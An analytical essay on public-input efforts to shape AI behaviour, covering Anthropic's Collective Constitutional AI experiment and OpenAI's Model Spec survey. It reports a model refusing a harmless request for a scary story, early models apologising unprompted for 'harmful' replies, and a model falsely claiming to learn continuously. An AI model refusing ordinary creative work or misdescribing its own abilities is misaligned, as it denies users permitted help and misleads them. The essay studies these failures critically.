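Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the public's 75 principles alongside the company's 58. The organisers labelled each principle with a word or two, matched the labels, and found that roughly half of the concepts overlapped.

Some of that overlap came from the seed statements. At least nine of the 21 appear in the public constitution, whole or merged, and five of those drew on Anthropic's text. "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive" appears word for word in both documents. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made no material difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. That may be true of the voting, and participants could reject seeds, as they did with one asking for respect for non-Western perspectives. But a count of shared concepts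 partly reflects the statements the organisers supplied.

The public constitution puts more weight on objectivity than Anthropic's does, with principles that favor balanced information on all sides and facts over opinion. It also has principles on giving clear, concise answers and on making responses accessible and flexible for people with disabilities, a subject that Anthropic's constitution does not specifically cover. More than half of the public principles encourage good behavior, such as being friendly or creative, while Anthropic's more often discourage bad behavior.

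Anthropic's constitution also covers subjects that the public's leaves out. Four of its principles concern offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. Three discourage posing as a medical, legal or financial expert. Most of the last 15 are about what an AI might want for itself, such as power, self-preservation or a lasting identity. The public wrote a few such rules, including that an AI should not rule humans and should have "the least jealousy" towards them. But the subject seems to have worried Anthropic's staff far more.

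### Shared values or easy agreement

To measure how far participants were divided, the organisers took the share who agreed with a statement, subtracted the share who disagreed, and calculated

$$PI=1-\left|\frac{n_{agree}}{n_{total}}-\frac{n_{disagree}}{n_{total}}\right|$$

This polarisation index is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The median was 0.25, equivalent to, for example, 80% agreeing, 5% disagreeing and 15% passing. An adjusted version that discounts passes had a median of 0.23. Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave, and suggest that public participation in AI could "potentially transcend partisan divides".

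The median depends heavily on what people happened to write. The statements the organisers later merged include a dozen about honesty and accuracy and ten about objectivity, and each counted separately in the median. If participants submit many versions of "tell the truth", the median falls, even if they are bitterly divided about everything else. The paper also has little evidence about partisan divides, because party was not included in the quotas or the analysis.

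Some statements failed because they had little support, such as "AI should not give advice", "AI should have emotion" and a call not to train AI on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. These results show that participants were not just agreeing with every statement they saw. But two seed statements failed because the groups disagreed about them. One would have put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would have put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Yet the constitution includes a principle in favour of the common good and another in favour of human autonomy. Participants accepted both values separately but did not reach consensus on statements that ranked one above the other.

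The organisers had tagged eight seed statements, including these two, as potentially controversial. None of the eight made it into the constitution, though a milder rule about conspiracy theories did. The method selects for consensus, so the constitution is bound to look harmonious.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers a more sceptical reading. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and agreement that AI should be helpful could be a similar "non-attitude". The paper suggests two tests. The first is to reword a statement and see whether support holds. The CCAI data contain such a pair, "The AI should be unbiased" and "AI should not have bias", and both apparently cleared the cut-off, which is mildly reassuring. The second is to force trade-offs and see whether people's general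 principles predict their choices, but CCAI included almost no forced trade-offs.

The CCAI team nearly used pairwise voting. They built a prototype on All Our Ideas, the pairwise platform from the OpenAI assembly, and debated which platform to use until shortly before launch. They chose Polis because CIP and Anthropic had both worked with it or its makers. Yet Small and colleagues, who built Polis, describe All Our Ideas as ideal where people generally agree with the options but have different priorities, which fits what CCAI found. Pairwise voting has its own bias towards general statements, but it would at least have indicated whether people cared more about kindness or candour.

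In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that voting without discussion produces "illusions of consensus" on Polis, because people vote on statements out of context and the software then finds a pattern that nobody has discussed. A Dutch civic association stopped using the platform after one trial for a similar reason. Its leader saw no substantive connection between the statements that Polis presented as common ground. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, has replied to such complaints that most people on social media read without writing, so a site where everyone can vote includes far more of them than a debate would.

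Megill is right about participation, but his point doesn't help much in interpreting the votes. If a chatbot has to say whether a vaccine is safe, one participant may want "all sides of a situation" to include the sceptics, while another expects the chatbot to stick to the evidence. Both can agree with the principles on balance and on facts, and they would discover their disagreement only by discussing the case. Huang and colleagues concede most of this. They write that deliberation could have produced "a more reflective public voice", that people who agree on a principle may disagree on how to apply it, and that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour, or having them judge particular cases.

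So the low polarisation probably reflects real agreement, though much more about the qualities people want in a chatbot than about what it should do when those qualities conflict. A constitution could record where the agreement stops. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. The two statements on liberty and the common good would then have stayed in the document, marked as contested. Somebody would still have to decide how to train a model on a contested provision, but participants could see that the question was open and who was answering it.

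## What public input changed in AI models

To test whether the public's constitution made a difference, Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, its smaller and cheaper chatbot at the time. It used the 75 principles from the public vote to train the Public model and its own 58 to train the Standard model. Everything else was the same, including the initial training data, the human ratings of helpfulness, the prompts and the random seeds.

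### The Public and Standard models

The Public model did as well as the Standard model on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and on GSM8K, which has school maths problems. Huang and colleagues also paid American raters to chat with two models at once and pick the better reply, 500 times for each pair of models. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and set the commercial Claude Instant 1.2's score at zero.

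| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (accuracy) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

In the last row, the Standard model's lead of 22 Elo points means an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-22/400})$, or about 53%, so raters found it more harmless only slightly more than half the time. The paper describes the gap as "only just statistically significant", although its abstract calls the models equivalent and the earlier blog post reported no significant difference. With 500 comparisons, a share of 53% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the direct comparisons alone wouldn't rule out a tie. The paper's table also labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but the text treats the higher score as the better one. The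 public's constitution probably made little difference to harmlessness, and any difference was slightly for the worse.

The clearest difference was in social bias. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question. In an invented example, the passage mentions that a wheelchair user and a cyclist applied for the same job, and the question is which of them was unreliable. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The Public model had a lower bias score than the Standard model on all nine of BBQ's social dimensions, with the largest reductions for disability and physical appearance. In the blog post, Huang and colleagues call the difference clear but small.

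A single Public model produced all nine results, so one lucky training run could have lowered every score together. If the constitutions made no difference, the chance of the Public model scoring lower on all nine would therefore probably be higher than the 1 in 512 expected from independent results.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's principle on accessibility explains the drop in disability bias. That is plausible, but bias about physical appearance also fell a lot, and no public principle mentions it. The public constitution's repeated emphasis on impartiality could explain both drops. A model trained on it may be more likely to say that it can't tell, which is the right answer when a passage leaves out the necessary facts.

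The political results fit this explanation. OpinionQA measures how closely a model's answers to questions from American opinion surveys resemble those of different groups. Both models resembled liberals slightly more than conservatives, but the Public model scored two to three percentage points lower than the Standard model for every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which people answering a survey seldom do. The lower scores are consistent with what participants had voted for, which was a balanced chatbot rather than one that shares their politics.

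### Principles at work in three replies

The researchers also published pairs of replies to the same prompts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model answered no and explained the evidence for the six Apollo landings. The Standard model replied that it had no view on such "controversial claims". The public had asked for facts over opinion, and in this case its constitution produced the more useful answer.

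When asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model began one about a girl alone in her house at night, while the Public model refused. The Public model's constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", and a refusal is always less scary than a ghost story. The participants who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary were not asked about ghost stories, and may have been thinking of threats or of machines that want power.

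The third prompt was about whether the model could learn new things. The Public model answered "Absolutely!" and added that it was designed to learn continuously and got smarter with more data. This was false, because a chatbot of this kind doesn't learn from its conversations as they happen, as the Standard model correctly answered. The paper attributes the Public model's answer to a principle that favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Participants presumably wanted an AI that improves, but the feedback model only compares two pieces of text, and the one that claims improvement fits the principle better whether or not the claim is true. The public constitution also calls for truthfulness several times, but training applied one principle at a time and left the model to resolve any conflicts.

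These examples show the effects a principle can have, but not how often they occur. Two of the researchers read both constitutions and wrote prompts they expected the models to answer differently. They also asked the models directly about principles. In one answer, the Public model expressed agreement with the public's rule against giving information without high confidence in it, and the paper counts this as a match. But the next sentence of that answer contained the objection that withholding information for lack of confidence "could limit transparency and meaningful exchange".

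### Whether models follow their principles

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. They also used prompts suited to Anthropic's own constitution for both models, which they call "likely a mistake" in their blog post. A model can learn from a principle only if the two responses being compared differ in the relevant way. If the prompt asks how to hack a neighbour's wifi, both responses are probably equally accessible to people with disabilities, so a feedback model applying a principle about accessibility would choose between them almost arbitrarily. The experiment may therefore understate the effect the public's principles could have.

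There was also only one final model for each constitution. Using the same random seeds removes one difference between the two runs, but it doesn't show how much two models with the same constitution would differ by chance, so nobody can be sure that a small gap in scores came from the principles.

Some of the most noticeable behaviour didn't depend on the constitution. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their previous "inappropriate and harmful" responses. The team traced this to the large share of harmlessness data in training and reduced its weight until human evaluators were happier with the balance. How readily a chatbot refuses is surely one of the things users care about most, and here it depended on a data weight that the public never saw.

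Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested individual principles. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's 58 principles, and had both the trained model and the original answer 300 prompts. For each principle, another copy of Llama-3-8B picked the answer that better fitted the principle. If the training had no effect, that copy would pick the trained model's answer about half the time.

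The model trained on the constitution won 63% of the comparisons on not being aggressive and 62% on being careful with medical advice. It won only 26% on friendliness and 25% on a principle the researchers labelled "Humanity First". Across all the principles, it won 45.5%, so by this measure the training made the model slightly worse at following the constitution. The researchers conclude that models learn specific prohibitions more easily than positive, abstract ideals. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the model scored lowest on a negatively worded principle.

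If the pattern holds, it is a problem for CCAI, because more than half of the public's principles are positive. In a separate part of the study, positively worded principles matched people's choices between responses better than negative ones did. People may therefore prefer the kind of principle that models learn less well from training.

However, Kyrychenko and colleagues tested a small model of their own, not the Public model. Its training was simpler, and a judge of the same size marked its answers. They also trained it on conversations about avoiding harm, which teach little about friendliness, so some of the failures may have the same cause as CCAI's problem with prompts. A second model, trained on only 15 of the 58 principles, did better on two of three safety tests and nearly as well on the third. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to repeat the experiment. CCAI's organisers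 may therefore not have needed to match the length of the two constitutions.

### What reached Claude

Anthropic had agreed only to train an experimental model, but it later used one principle from the public's constitution in its commercial models. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's technical description of the models it announced in March 2024, says the company added a principle from CCAI on respect for disability rights. Under this principle, Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were ones Anthropic had published in May 2023.

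This change to a commercial product came from the votes of people outside the company. Anthropic also credits the principle with lowering Claude's stereotype bias. That claim goes beyond the CCAI evidence, because the experiment replaced the whole constitution at once and couldn't isolate the effect of one principle.

The principle Anthropic chose to add filled a gap in its constitution without overruling anyone. Huang and colleagues argue in a policy memo on the project that public input can reveal blind spots in a model's design, and this principle is a good example. But public input matters most where the public and the company want different things. The public's heavier emphasis on objectivity would have been a harder test of Anthropic's willingness to give way.

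Participants had reason to expect more influence. They read on the voting page that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab" and that the organisers would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". Their part in the lab's decisions amounted to one principle, and the rules were used to instruct only a model that customers never used.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long prose document that explains the company's reasoning. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote most of it, and her colleague Joe Carlsmith wrote substantial parts. The company sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models rather than votes from a sample of the public. The constitution covers Anthropic's mainline production models but not necessarily those it uses internally or for special purposes, so even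 a constitution written by the public might not have governed every model the company trains.

The new format also makes CCAI's method harder to repeat, because organisers can't add a popular statement to an essay as its own principle, as they could with a list of one-line principles. Members of the public could still say how a model should handle particular cases and leave the drafting to someone else, which is roughly what OpenAI tried.

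### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to the document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger effort. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For every prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. They had to read English but could write in their own language.

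OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec, which participants never read, and rank the same responses by it. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. CCAI had found a similar consensus on general virtues, but because OpenAI asked about cases, it could also identify the topics on which that consensus did not hold.

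The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had earlier training on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and would have appeared whatever the Spec said. An obvious control would be to have the same model rank the responses without the Spec.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into amendments. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes. For example, the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal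 intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group for manipulation. The new text, which mostly clarified the existing rule, allows such content for "an unspecified or broad audience", including content about a particular politician or party.

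OpenAI was less accommodating where participants wanted the rules to change. Many favoured letting the model write political content for specific audiences, but the company refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but postponed it until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, gives the same account and adds that the company kept the final decision.

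OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists this among the survey's limitations. It did return to many of them for another purpose. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the survey answers into rubrics, lists of things a good response to a particular prompt should do or avoid. One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the legal risks and not to repeat the stereotype. Some also wanted a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone.

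The team then asked 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response with the higher rubric score won a little over 60% of the individual comparisons, a modest result, though people also disagree with each other. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about three quarters of the time. Outsiders can use the rubrics to check whether a new model has moved towards what participants wanted, which they could not do with CCAI. The rubrics come in two versions, one that keeps the conflicting criteria and a shorter one with about four compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the group, so anyone who uses it alone will miss minority views.

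### Who controls the result

Companies kept control of these exercises throughout. Anthropic and CIP together decided who could vote and how to turn the votes into principles, and Anthropic alone decided what to do with the experimental model's constitution afterwards. OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the responses and judged the proposals. Its participants could tell the company that it was too strict about erotica, but they had no way to raise a subject that the prompts left out.

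According to Andresen, CIP said in 2023 that running many pilots is the best way to find out what works. That was a good answer for a first attempt, and the methods did improve. CCAI's organisers wished they had asked about particular cases, and OpenAI later did. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in collective alignment. But the case for pilots weakens with each round that gives participants no more power than the last. So far the public has had the most influence over the least important model, an experimental one that used all 75 of the public's principles, only one of which went into Claude 3.

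The better defence of company control is that experts can see risks that survey participants may miss. Participants in OpenAI's study judged each prompt in isolation. A campaign message written for one voter may seem harmless, or even helpful, but become dangerous when somebody sends a different one to each of ten million voters. OpenAI was probably right to hesitate. Still, participants could have understood the danger if someone had explained it. A citizens' assembly would have heard from experts on political manipulation before it voted. The problem OpenAI identified is a reason to give the public more information and time, but only a weak reason to leave the decision with the company.

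Binding a company to a public text also has risks. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is far too early to make Claude's constitution hard to amend, since it is "at best a second draft" and circumstances will change quickly. The false claim about learning supports his argument, because a developer who finds that a popular principle makes a model produce false statements should be able to fix the principle immediately. But the public could control amendments without making them slow. A standing public panel could approve them within weeks, or let the company make urgent repairs and review them afterwards.

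In *Examining Constitutional AI*, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues look to existing standards instead. They question whether Anthropic should call its document a constitution, and recommend that the company cite the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, along with other human rights law. Critics could then hold Anthropic to a text it didn't write. But such standards are too general to settle whether a chatbot should tell ghost stories, and the guiding principles are not legally binding.

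As a smaller step, companies could show participants how they used their answers. OpenAI's 2025 report listed which proposals the company had adopted or refused and gave reasons, which was a considerable improvement on its two-paragraph reply to the 2023 assembly. When the company went back to 685 of the same people for the rubric study, it could also have shown them the new wording of the Spec and asked whether they agreed with it.
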